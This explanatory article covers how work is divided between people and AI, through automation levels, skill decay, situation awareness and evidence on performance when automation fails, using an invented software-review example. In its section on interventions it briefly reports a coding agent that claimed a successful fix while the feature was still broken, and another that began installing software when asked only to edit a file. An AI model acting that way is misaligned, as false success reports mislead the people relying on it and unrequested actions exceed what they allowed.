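# Dividing work between people and AI: effects on workload, skills and resilience

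## What is divided between people and AI, and what the division affects

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other to do a job. Examples are a radiologist reading scans alongside an AI detector and a group of programmers whose code an AI system checks. The allocation is the division of the job's functions between the people and the AI, including who has the final say on each. It affects how hard people work, what they notice, which abilities they keep, and how well the team copes when the AI stops working or makes a mistake.

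The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed research on people working with AI in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). The report counts an AI system as a team member if it has its own roles and responsibilities and works interdependently with the other members. The system need not resemble a person, and the report's preferred comparison is with working animals. Nor do people give up control by teaming up with AI, because who controls whom is a separate choice. The report focuses mainly on military operations, but many of its research objectives also apply elsewhere.

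Even a highly automated electricity network needs people to supervise, adjust, maintain and improve it, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation*, quoting earlier work. The useful question is usually which functions the machine performs, how much of each it does, and for how long. A spelling checker can underline a doubtful word, offer a correction, or replace the word without asking. These are different levels of automation, meaning how much of a given function the machine does. The writer can also switch the checker off for an hour. The National Academies committee uses the term "flexible autonomy" for an arrangement in which the level can change during the work. It notes that people could in theory do most tasks by hand at some times and with varying amounts of automation at others.

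### From lists to levels to ironies

Early proposals for dividing work between people and machines were lists. In 1951 American psychologists planning the future of air traffic control listed what people did better than machines (detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, exercising judgement) and what machines did better (speed, force, repetitive work, deduction, several operations at once). A designer who followed such a list literally would give each function to whichever side is better at it. Bainbridge calls this the "Fitts list" approach, after the psychologist Paul Fitts, and objects that it leaves out how the person and the computer fit together and how to maintain the person's skill and motivation.

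Four decades later, the National Academies committee made a similar criticism. It added that members of long-lived teams need some overlap in their roles so that one can take over when another is absent. A list that assigns each function only to its best performer provides no such overlap.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a scale of automation for remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It runs from the person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting on its own. Later researchers also classified automation by the stage of the task it handles: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, or carrying it out.

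Bainbridge argues that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that the operator can maintain only by using them, and the automation has removed the opportunity to do so.

Bainbridge illustrates this with examples from factories and chemical plants. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills of this kind deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may handle the controls like a novice. The operator also has to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill and a lighter workload than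 usual.

Knowledge, like manual skill, depends on practice. People retrieve what they know more easily if they use it often, and they build up working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of the early 1980s depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that a later generation would not have those operators' skills. She also concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training.

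*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that reasons from other people's studies of process plants and aircraft. It argues that automation erodes skill but doesn't estimate how fast. Its points about the fine control of physical processes have no obvious counterpart in office work. Its points about knowledge probably do apply, since someone diagnosing a fault in a program also relies on knowledge gained by doing the work.

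The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) also describes a growing number of jobs in which operators had a great deal of responsibility and very little to do. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* presents case studies from three fields that rely heavily on technology, and they show that the original ironies remained even though systems had become faster and more reliable.

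### Workload, situation awareness, skill decay and resilience

Workload is the mental demand a job places on a person, relative to that person's capacity. A driver who chats easily on an empty road falls silent at a busy junction in heavy rain. The same junction demands more of a learner than of a taxi driver, so workload depends on the person as well as the task.

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to come next. A cook with three pans on the stove knows that the onions are browning, that the heat is too high and that they will burn in about a minute. Someone who has just walked in sees the same pans but knows much less, even if they are the better cook.

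Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of use. Bainbridge illustrates it by asking readers to recall a school subject they once passed an exam in and have not thought about since. The term does not cover people who never had the ability. A recruit who joins after the AI is introduced may never acquire it, and a refresher course designed to restore old knowledge will not teach it to them.

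Resilience is a team's capacity to keep working acceptably through disruptions it did not plan for. If a restaurant's oven fails during dinner, the kitchen shows resilience by improvising a shorter menu and continuing to serve. Having a spare oven is also useful, but that is planning for a particular failure rather than resilience. The National Academies likewise emphasize flexible and innovative responses to change and disruption in their definition.

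These quantities can change separately. In an experiment by Kaber and Endsley (2004), which the National Academies committee cites, the level of automation mainly affected situation awareness, while the share of time under automatic control mainly affected workload. Describing an allocation only by its level of automation therefore leaves out a factor that affects people's workload.

Team performance also needs two measurements. Routine performance is how well people and AI do together while the AI works as intended. Failure performance is how well the team does when the AI stops or makes a mistake and people have to cope. More automation can improve routine performance and worsen failure performance.

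### Why a person may fail to take over

A handover happens when a function passes from AI to a person, or back. People may fail at a handover because they haven't followed events, trust the machine too much, or have lost the skill. These failures often look the same from outside, because in each case the person does nothing or does the wrong thing.

A person who is able to do the work may still not know the current situation if they have not been following events. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They carried in their heads a set of predictions and half-made decisions that they could not get from a glance at the instruments. Someone who must act at once has to act without this knowledge, so the remedy is to give them time and information. If stopping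 the process is cheap and simple, the machine can shut it down automatically. If not, well-rehearsed first responses can give the operator a few minutes to work out what is going on.

Too much trust causes harm earlier, before anyone realises that a handover is due. Operators do not check a machine effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Attitude explains only part of this. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could watch a display for only about half an hour when little happened on it. Telling people to pay attention will therefore not help much, and neither will making them keep a log, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, as do machines that fail conspicuously instead of getting gradually worse. The National Academies committee observes that clearer displays of what an AI system is doing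 help only once the person is looking.

A person may also notice the failure promptly and understand the situation well, but no longer be able to do the job. Alarms and briefings do not help with this. The person needs practice, either through a short spell of hands-on work in each shift or through time on a simulator. Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

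Researchers often describe people as "out of the loop" when they are slow to detect a problem and slow to understand it. The phrase covers both inattention and missing context, but not lost skill. These three causes reinforce each other, since a person who trusts the machine stops watching, loses track of events and gets no practice. They are still worth separating after an incident, by asking whether a warning, ten minutes with the recent history, or a month of doing the work would have helped.

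The choice matters because the wrong remedy can make the problem worse. One proposal for keeping operators alert is to give them more events to detect. Bainbridge warns against doing this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would then stop trusting it. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) uses "irony" for any solution that enlarges the problem it was meant to reduce, and applies the idea to training, procedures and design as well as automation.

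### What the National Academies found unknown

By 2022 researchers had studied the effects of automation on workload, situation awareness and immediate performance in some depth. The National Academies committee concluded that the division of responsibilities and the way it shifts over time significantly affect all three, in both routine and novel situations.

The committee was much less sure about other effects, and called for research on how the design of the interaction between people and AI affects skill retention, training requirements, job satisfaction and resilience. It also found a lack of models that could predict a team's performance in both routine and failure conditions, and a lack of ways to predict how people will change their behaviour once an AI system is introduced.

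Effects on workload are probably better understood because an experimenter can measure them in an afternoon with volunteers and a simulator, whereas skill and job satisfaction may take months to change. The committee does cite a 2016 study in which alternating automated and manual work improved skill retention. But in 2022 managers had no established method of predicting how a proposed allocation of work would affect their staff's abilities over two years.

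### An invented example: ten engineers and an AI checker

The following case and its figures are invented. A software company has ten engineers who review changes to its programs before customers receive them. Each works a 480-minute day. Together they receive 200 changes a day, of which 4 are seriously faulty. An AI checker also examines the changes, but it is out of service on 2 per cent of working days.

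| Invented figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Engineers | 10 |
| Working day | 480 minutes each |
| Changes to review | 200 a day |
| Seriously faulty changes | 4 a day |
| Days on which the AI is out of service | 2 per cent |

The company is choosing between two ways to divide the work. In the advisory arrangement, the AI marks suspect passages and an engineer decides on every change. In the delegated arrangement, the AI approves or rejects changes, and engineers see only those it passes up to them. Both arrangements could use the same software, but they differ in who makes the final decision and how much of the code engineers read in an ordinary week.

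Suppose the AI misses a serious fault while otherwise working normally. Under the advisory arrangement, an engineer still decides whether to approve the change and may catch the fault, unless months of reliable marking have led the engineer to read only the marked passages. Under the delegated arrangement, if the AI approves the change, it reaches customers without an engineer seeing it.

On the fiftieth day the checker is down, and the usual 200 changes arrive. The engineers have 4,800 minutes between them, which allows at most 24 minutes per change. Under the advisory arrangement, they lose the AI's marks but were already making the decisions themselves. Under the delegated arrangement, they have to take back work the AI had been doing, on programs that have changed in ways they did not see, and some of them may not have reviewed an ordinary change from start to finish for months.

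## Describing who does what

People could disagree about who does what even after reading the one-sentence descriptions of the advisory and delegated arrangements. For example, "The AI approves or rejects changes" doesn't specify whether an approved change goes to customers at once, whether an engineer can stop it, or who has to explain a fault afterwards. A usable description answers these questions for each part of the job.

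### Ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank's scale for underwater vehicles has ten levels. Later authors usually reproduce it in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
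| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

People still apply the scale to AI. VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents* quotes levels 3, 6 and 9 and predicts that most AI agents will fall below level 10.

Two people are more likely to assign a system the same level if they ask what happens when the person using it does nothing. The computer acts anyway from level 6 upwards, but not at levels 1 to 5. The upper levels differ in when the person finds out about the action. For example, a bank that blocks a suspicious payment and always texts the customer afterwards is at level 7, however it describes the service. The lower levels differ in how many options the person sees.

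A level number also needs the name of its scale. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) adapted an eight-level scale from NASA and named each level. At its level 4, "task delegation", the machine carries out its own proposal if the person has not chosen one in time, whereas at Sheridan and Verplank's level 4 it only makes a suggestion. The paper describes the person at its level 4 as "in the loop", even though the machine acts if that person doesn't respond, so this kind of label can't replace asking what happens when the person does nothing.

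### Four stages and a partial ranking

The ten levels mostly describe decisions, which are only part of a task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore proposed assigning a separate level to each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A car's navigation system collects traffic reports, estimates the journey time on each road and picks a route, but the driver still steers. Its level of automation is high at the first two stages, lower at the third because the driver can ignore the route, and zero at the fourth.

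Researchers combine levels and stages into a ranking called the degree of automation. A system ranks higher if it has a higher level of automation at the same stage, the same level at a later stage, or a higher level across more stages. These conventions let researchers compare experiments, but they don't measure how much more automated one system is than another.

Four numbers can describe a system's automation, one for each stage in order, where 0 means no automation, 1 a low level and 2 a high level. A system coded (2, 2, 0, 0) has a higher degree of automation than one coded (2, 1, 0, 0). But a system coded (2, 2, 0, 0) might be a tool that writes a full account of what is wrong with a software change and leaves the verdict to an engineer, while one coded (2, 1, 1, 0) marks a few passages and suggests a verdict. The ranking cannot order these two, because the first automates more of the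 analysis and the second more of the decision. Both codes add up to 4, but the sum is meaningless because there is no unit for how much analysis equals one step of decision-making.

### Coding the two arrangements

One way to code a whole job is to assign levels to its parts separately, as a naval project did. Van Tuijn and colleagues first designed two control schemes for a fleet of uncrewed boats, one at level 4 throughout and the other at level 6, where the machine acts first and the person can intervene only afterwards. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario of rising urgency and did not prefer either one throughout. The team then mixed the levels, so that the machine gathers and interprets information at level 6 and proposes ranked actions at level 4. It carries out routine manoeuvres on its own but waits for approval before doing anything dangerous or escalatory. Two more experts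 reviewed this version favourably. Four experts' opinions of a prototype cannot establish that crews would perform better with mixed levels, but they do suggest that a single level was too crude for the whole job.

The table below codes the review of a single change in the same way. The example is invented, as are the details added here to fill some gaps in the original description. The delegated arrangement has two columns because the AI handles some changes alone and escalates others to a person.

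| | Advisory | Delegated: AI decides | Delegated: AI passes the change up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering (reading the change and the code around it) | AI and engineer | AI | AI, then engineer |
| Analysing (finding possible faults) | AI marks passages; engineer judges them and looks for others | AI | AI, then engineer |
| Choosing (approve or reject) | Engineer, level 1 | AI, level 9 | Engineer, level 1 |
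| Carrying out (release, or return to the author) | Engineer | AI | Engineer |
| Who can override the AI | The engineer, who can disregard any mark | Nobody before release | The engineer |
| Who answers for the result | The engineer who decided | The lead engineer, named in advance | The engineer who decided |
| How long the AI runs before anyone looks | Until an engineer opens the change, the same day | No limit | Until an engineer opens the change, the same day |

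The advisory arrangement is at level 1 for choosing because the AI marks passages but gives no verdict. In the delegated arrangement, the AI decides alone. It does more at every stage than in the advisory arrangement, so the two can be ranked, with the delegated arrangement higher.

Splitting the delegated arrangement also shows that the AI alone decides which changes to refer to a person, a decision the original sentence left out. The number it refers matters because an AI that referred all 200 would put the company almost back in the advisory arrangement, even with the same software and official policy.

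The last three rows are not part of the levels or the stages, and a company could easily leave them out. The "No limit" entry is the most likely to cause disagreement. An engineer could withdraw a faulty change after release, but only after someone, perhaps a customer, noticed the fault.

### Autonomy levels for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions with software tools, such as editing files, running programs or sending messages. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

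1. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the tasks with the agent and can take over any of them.
3. A consultant gives advice and preferences but has no direct way to take over.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential step.
5. An observer can read the log and switch the agent off.

On this scale, the advisory engineers are close to operators. The delegated engineers are close to approvers, but the fit is loose because an approver signs off consequential steps, and the company would have to decide whether releasing a change to customers is consequential.

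Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before each action, while a simple one that runs calculations unsupervised all day has a lot. They suggest that an outside body could certify the maximum autonomy an agent may have, given its model, tools and surroundings. A developer who changed any of these would have to renew the certificate.

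Their proposed test for assigning a level fits this definition less well, because it measures capability as well as autonomy. The tester first runs the agent without help. If the agent reaches a set success rate, it is assigned the observer level. If it fails, the tester adds approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. But an agent built to run alone could fail the first round because it is not good enough, and would then get a lower level than its design warrants.

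### How long agents run and how often people step in

Levels describe what people have permitted. Developers of coding agents also have records of what people do, and published some of these records in 2026.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each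 step to watching and intervening, but acknowledges that it could also mean experienced users take on harder work. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it.

Those figures come from a period when Claude Code asked for approval by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97 per cent of these requests, though they rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented for approval. In August 2026 the company began making the default an automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. The earlier setting is nominally at level 5, since a person approved every action, but a 97 per cent approval rate doesn't show whether people checked the commands and found them harmless or clicked without reading. The new setting does not fit the ten levels well because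 they have no place for a second machine that approves the actions of the first, so a description of such a system has to name the checker too.

OpenAI's *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measures running time differently, adding up all the time that a user's agents are active in a day, including pauses of up to 30 minutes. On 11 June 2026 the median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of running time on Codex, the company's agent. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours, which is possible because the total counts each agent separately when several run at once. In the week before, 28.6 per cent of Codex users at OpenAI had at least five agents running at once. Outside the company, about two thirds of users never ran two at once.

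None of this can be compared with Anthropic's 45 seconds, which is the length of a single turn. Neither figure measures the time before anyone looks, the last row of the coding table, because a user may watch an agent closely for ten minutes or leave it alone for one. To fill in that row, the company in the example would have to record when an engineer first opened each change the AI handled.

Some published figures instead describe the size of the task. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026, 25.6 per cent of sampled individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours, though an AI model made the estimates. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimate that agents could finish 46 per cent of research tasks of that length by themselves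 in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. That estimate does not show whether people should let agents do these tasks alone.

Interventions also differ in kind. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts programmers' objections to coding agents into corrections, rejections and failure reports, and treats interruptions separately. In one of its examples, a user asked for an edit to a text file and stopped the agent when it began installing software. In another, the agent reported a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. A single count of "interventions" would not distinguish stopping an agent during its work from finding a fault after it has reported success.

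### The case against levels

The National Academies committee names three groups of critics who consider levels of automation unscientific or of little use. Dekker and Woods (2002) reject the assumption that a machine can take over a person's function and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Automation creates new tasks and alters old ones. Under the delegated arrangement, the engineers handle fewer changes, but they also have to judge the odd cases without the ordinary ones for comparison, and somebody has to monitor the AI. Dekker and Woods think the important design problem is how people and machines will work together, which a list of who does what does not address.

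In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the American defence department, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It objected that the levels focus designers on the computer, although people and computers perform the mission together. A single level also suggests a fixed setting, whereas a mission involves many functions whose balance shifts as it goes on.

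Bradshaw and colleagues (2013) list the belief that levels of autonomy are useful as one of seven "myths" about autonomous systems. They argue that autonomy is not a single quantity, because being able to manage without help is different from being free to choose what to do, and a machine may have either in some circumstances but not in others.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning add evidence from complex workplaces. They were replying to the engineer David Kaber, who had defended levels of automation while conceding that the experiments conflict. By their count, only four of the 18 experiments in the main pooled analysis used participants other than students. Routine performance improved with more automation in one of the four, worsened in another and did not change in the other two. Their own experiment with nuclear plant operators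 did not follow the predicted pattern either. They argue that, after 65 years, researchers should question the concept and stop asking for finer versions of it.

They also describe two industries that tried using levels of automation. Several airlines wrote policies around a strict hierarchy of levels but later dropped it, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other aids in many ways that don't form a simple order. A group working on automated oil drilling discussed levels over five or six meetings. At a workshop in 2014, the speaker asked whether anyone found the idea useful, and nobody did.

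Another complaint is that levels of automation narrow the questions designers ask. Jamieson and Skraaning were helping to plan highly automated nuclear plants. They needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that coordinates the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. Research on levels gave them no guidance on either question.

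Kaber and the engineer Mica Endsley answered the critics in 2018. According to the National Academies committee's summary, they argued that levels of automation give the vague word "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and offer a systematic way to study how automation affects workload, situation awareness and performance. They also argued that levels can change during the work, and that designers have to decide how much the machine will do whether or not they use a scale. Kaber adds that levels are useful, and that researchers should hesitate to discard the best thing they can offer designers before they have a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts badly is not useful, and that the lack of an alternative is no reason to keep it. The committee considered the critics refuted, but its view is not independent, because Endsley chaired it.

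The two sides are partly arguing about different uses of levels. The critics' case is strongest against using them for prediction, at least for skilled people in complicated jobs. Someone who knows only that an arrangement is at level 9 should not expect to predict how the engineers will perform. Levels are easier to defend as a way of recording an allocation. The airlines' trouble came from forcing several aids into one hierarchy, and coding each function separately avoids it. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipate this solution and object that it produces descriptions of unique situations instead of general laws. That is a serious objection for a scientist, but a company recording its own allocation needs such a description. The criticism that levels leave out how people and machines depend on each other applies to both uses.

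### Interdependence analysis

The National Academies committee points to methods by Matthew Johnson and colleagues for comparing ways to distribute work. In Johnson's interdependence analysis, an analyst breaks a task into parts and notes who could do each part, and whether they could do it reliably alone, only with help, or not at all. The analyst also notes whether another team member could help, and whether that help is essential or would just make the work faster or more reliable. The analyst then uses these notes to work out what each side must be able to see, predict and change in the other's work.

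The task in this example is to decide whether a change to how the example company's program rounds customers' bills is seriously faulty. The entries below are invented.

| Part of the task | AI | Engineer | What each must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find every place the change affects | Can do it alone | Can do it alone but may miss places; the AI's help makes this more reliable | The engineer must see where the AI searched and what it could not open |
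| Establish what the change is for | Can do it only if the author has written the purpose down | Can do it alone, by asking the author | The AI must see the stated purpose; the engineer must see whether the AI had one |
| Judge whether the new bills are acceptable | Can help by calculating sample bills; needs an engineer's judgement | Can do it alone; sample bills make it faster | The engineer must see bills from before and after the change; the AI must see the company's billing rules |

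The second row shows a weakness in the delegated arrangement. When a change has no written purpose, the AI needs an engineer's help, but it gets that help only by passing the change to one, and it may not detect that anything is missing. The company could require the AI to pass every change without a stated purpose to an engineer. The AI would still be at level 9 for the changes it decided itself, so the level would not reflect the improvement.

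The table also gives a first idea of what happens when the checker is down. Without the AI, an engineer can still do every part of the review, but will probably miss some of the places that the change affects. If any entry read "cannot do it without the AI", the review would have to wait until the checker was working again.

Interdependence analysis takes a lot of work, because the company would need a table like this for each main kind of change. Two analysts might well disagree about what an engineer can do reliably alone, and the entries are judgements until someone tests them, for instance by giving engineers old changes with known faults to check without AI. It makes sense to code the whole job by level and stage first, and to save interdependence analysis for the tasks where the AI acts before anyone checks its work.

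## Estimating performance when the AI works and when it fails

In the running example, the delegated arrangement has a higher degree of automation than the advisory one. The company wants to know how that difference will affect the number of serious faults it catches on ordinary days and on days when the checker is down.

Many researchers expect more automation to improve performance when the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The main evidence for it is a 2014 meta-analysis by the psychologist Linda Onnasch and three colleagues, which pooled the results of earlier experiments.

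### Eighteen experiments, pooled by rank

Each of the 18 experiments compared at least two degrees of automation, in tasks such as process control and air traffic control. Some experimenters measured how quickly people found a fault, and others measured how often they made the right decision. A meta-analysis usually converts such results into a standard effect size before combining them. Few of the original papers reported one, so Onnasch's team combined ranks instead.

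Within each experiment, the team ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with fully manual work at the bottom. They also ranked the same conditions by results, giving two conditions different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. For example, if one of three conditions beat the other two, and those two did not differ significantly, it got rank 3 and the others each got rank 1.5.

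The team then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, for each experiment. To find it, one compares every pair of conditions, counts the pairs in which the more automated condition scored higher, subtracts the pairs in which it scored lower, and divides by the number of pairs, with a correction for ties. Tau is +1 if more automation always went with higher scores and −1 if it always went with lower ones. These are the averages across experiments:

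| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | under .001 |
| Performance after returning to manual work | 9 | −.34 | .03 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |

The effects are all in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the routine result is much better supported than the rest. The tests were one-sided, meaning they looked for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double the p-values, and only the routine result would stay below the usual threshold of .05. Results also varied across experiments. Of the nine that measured a return to manual work, five pointed to worse performance after more automation and four did not. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

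These numbers measure how consistent an effect was, not how large. In an experiment with two conditions, a single significant difference gives a tau of +1 or −1, whether performance changed by 5 or 50 per cent. The company therefore can't use −.34 to predict how many faults its engineers will miss.

The nine experiments also measured only one kind of failure, in which the automation broke down completely and people had to do the whole task by hand. That resembles a day when the checker is out of service, not an ordinary day when it is running but approves a faulty change.

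### The boundary between analysing and choosing

The meta-analysis is often the basis for more specific advice to let machines gather and analyse information but keep people involved in choosing what to do. Six of the 18 experiments compared automation on either side of the boundary between analysing information and choosing actions. Among these, the average correlation with routine performance rose to +.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown reached −.90. Onnasch's team suggested that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation, and so cope better when they have to take over.

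This matters to the company because the boundary runs between its two options.

But the −.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, because the other four have no figure for the return to manual work. The two figures, −.816 and −1, average about −.91. The same three researchers ran both experiments.

One of the two, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), tested 56 engineering students as they looked after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, such as an oxygen valve, the student had to diagnose the fault, order the right repair and keep the air breathable in the meantime. A quarter of the students worked by hand throughout. The rest had one of three aids. The first gave a diagnosis, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third did both and carried out the actions once the student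 agreed. The students with aids worked by hand for a 40-minute block, then with the aid for three blocks, then by hand again.

While the aids worked, students using any of the three diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91 per cent in the manual group. Those with the most automated aid ordered the correct repair after about 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 seconds for those using the other two.

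When the aids were gone, students in all three groups diagnosed faults about as accurately as at the start, and faster, probably because of practice. The only sign of harm from using the aids was in how long the oxygen level stayed out of range. Students who had used either of the two simpler aids had improved on this measure since the first block, while those who had used the most automated aid had got slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence of harm weak.

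The drop also did not occur where the boundary theory predicts. An aid that recommends actions is already past the boundary, yet students who had used one recovered much like those whose aid only gave a diagnosis. Of the three pairs of aids, one is tied, and in the other two the more automated aid led to worse results. Correcting for the tie gives a correlation of −2/√(3 × 2), or −.816, the figure in the meta-analysis.

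This experiment suggests a small disadvantage when the machine carries out the actions, but it gives no reason to think the danger begins when the machine chooses them. The finding still applies to the delegated arrangement, because there the AI both chooses the actions and carries them out. Anyone who cites −.90 as proof of a sharp boundary is relying on one other experiment.

### Professional operators in a nuclear simulator

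Most participants in the pooled experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures either manually or with software that automated them to one of three degrees. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and failure performance did not appear.

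Two other studies from the same programme gave similar results. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 talk by Jamieson and Skraaning, described an earlier experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting performance during failures, awareness or workload. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and were free to ignore the software, so the experiment is weak evidence about crews. In an exploratory study from 2009, automation brought a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power while operators supported the automation. Experts identified 17 moments when a crew had probably lost track of events, but closer analysis did not show the expected loss of performance.

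Wickens, Onnasch and two other researchers, three of the four from the meta-analysis team, replied to the 2020 paper. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* points out that the software in that study never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, and the software kept helping the crew. More help may well make a crew better at dealing with a broken valve. In the company example, this is like testing engineers on a difficult fault while the checker is still running, then drawing conclusions about how they would perform during an outage.

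The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. Each condition had eight crews, which Wickens and colleagues argue may be too few to detect a drop in performance even if there was one.

The two sides disagree about situation awareness because they disagree about how to measure it. Jamieson and Skraaning asked operators how important various plant readings were at a given moment. Wickens and colleagues reply that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. In the 2018 talk, Jamieson and Skraaning defended the measure by saying that it had responded to changes of scenario and worked well in another experiment on teamwork.

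Jamieson and Skraaning also had the crews rate how far out of the loop they felt, and these ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. They gave the ratings little weight because performance had not changed. Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserved more, since the questions were directly about the problem under study.

The reply shows that the nuclear experiment doesn't test what happens when automation breaks down, but it doesn't show that professionals suffer the trade-off. The meta-analysis includes few experiments with experienced staff, and one of them, on air traffic controllers, found no relation between automation and any of the outcomes. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for real workplaces. Experiments on students make the trade-off a plausible risk for companies with skilled staff, but nobody has yet measured it well in such companies.

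### Failures that nobody announces

An outage is easy to notice, so the engineers know they have to review the changes themselves when the checker is down. If the checker runs normally but gives a wrong answer, someone has to realise that it is wrong before anyone can take over.

Manzey and colleagues tested this too. Near the end of the last block with the aids, each aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time. The students knew the aid was not perfect and had been told to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Even so, 18 of the 42 students with aids followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

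Of the 18 who followed the aid, 11 had opened every reading needed to show that the aid was wrong, but they spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error. Similarly, a company that requires engineers to open every file before approving a change could have full compliance and still release a faulty change.

The degree of automation made no reliable difference to this error. Between 36 and 50 per cent of each group followed the wrong diagnosis, and the figure was lowest for the most automated aid. Earlier experiments, which Manzey and colleagues review, had found that errors by more automated aids did more harm. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two aids for pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. One identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and the other also recommended what to do. Pilots made better decisions with either aid than without one when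 the aid was correct, but worse decisions when it was wrong, and the harm was greater with the aid that made recommendations. The pilots could feel from the movement of the aircraft that something did not fit, but often followed the advice anyway. Rovira and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern in military command decisions.

These two experiments are better evidence than the −.90 for being cautious about letting a machine choose. But they are about bad advice, so they provide little evidence of how well people manage with no advice.

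*Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022) later measured both kinds of failure. Participants in a simulated submarine had to track and classify ships and other contacts. Some had no automation, some received recommended classifications, and some had a system that entered the classifications itself. Late in the task, the automation began to misclassify contacts.

The participants whose system acted for them had a lower workload than those without automation and did their other tasks just as well. They also had no less situation awareness and were no less able to return to manual work. But they were less likely to notice the automation's error than participants who received recommendations, and just after the error they classified less accurately than people who had worked manually, because they didn't know they had to take over. Participants who received recommendations did worse on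 their other tasks than people with no automation, possibly because reading and judging advice takes time.

Silent failures can also slow people down without making them less accurate. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students directed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the system highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would come too close. For the other half, the system prevented these conflicts by itself. Both systems missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

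The students with the more automated system resolved about the same share of the missed conflicts as the other group, but took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones they resolved, a moderate difference. A 12-second delay can matter a great deal when two aircraft are in conflict but hardly matters in a review that may take 20 minutes, so the result should worry an air traffic service and mildly reassure the software company. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure how well the two groups dealt with conflicts when the system worked, so the experiment covers only the part of the trade-off that concerns performance when the system fails.

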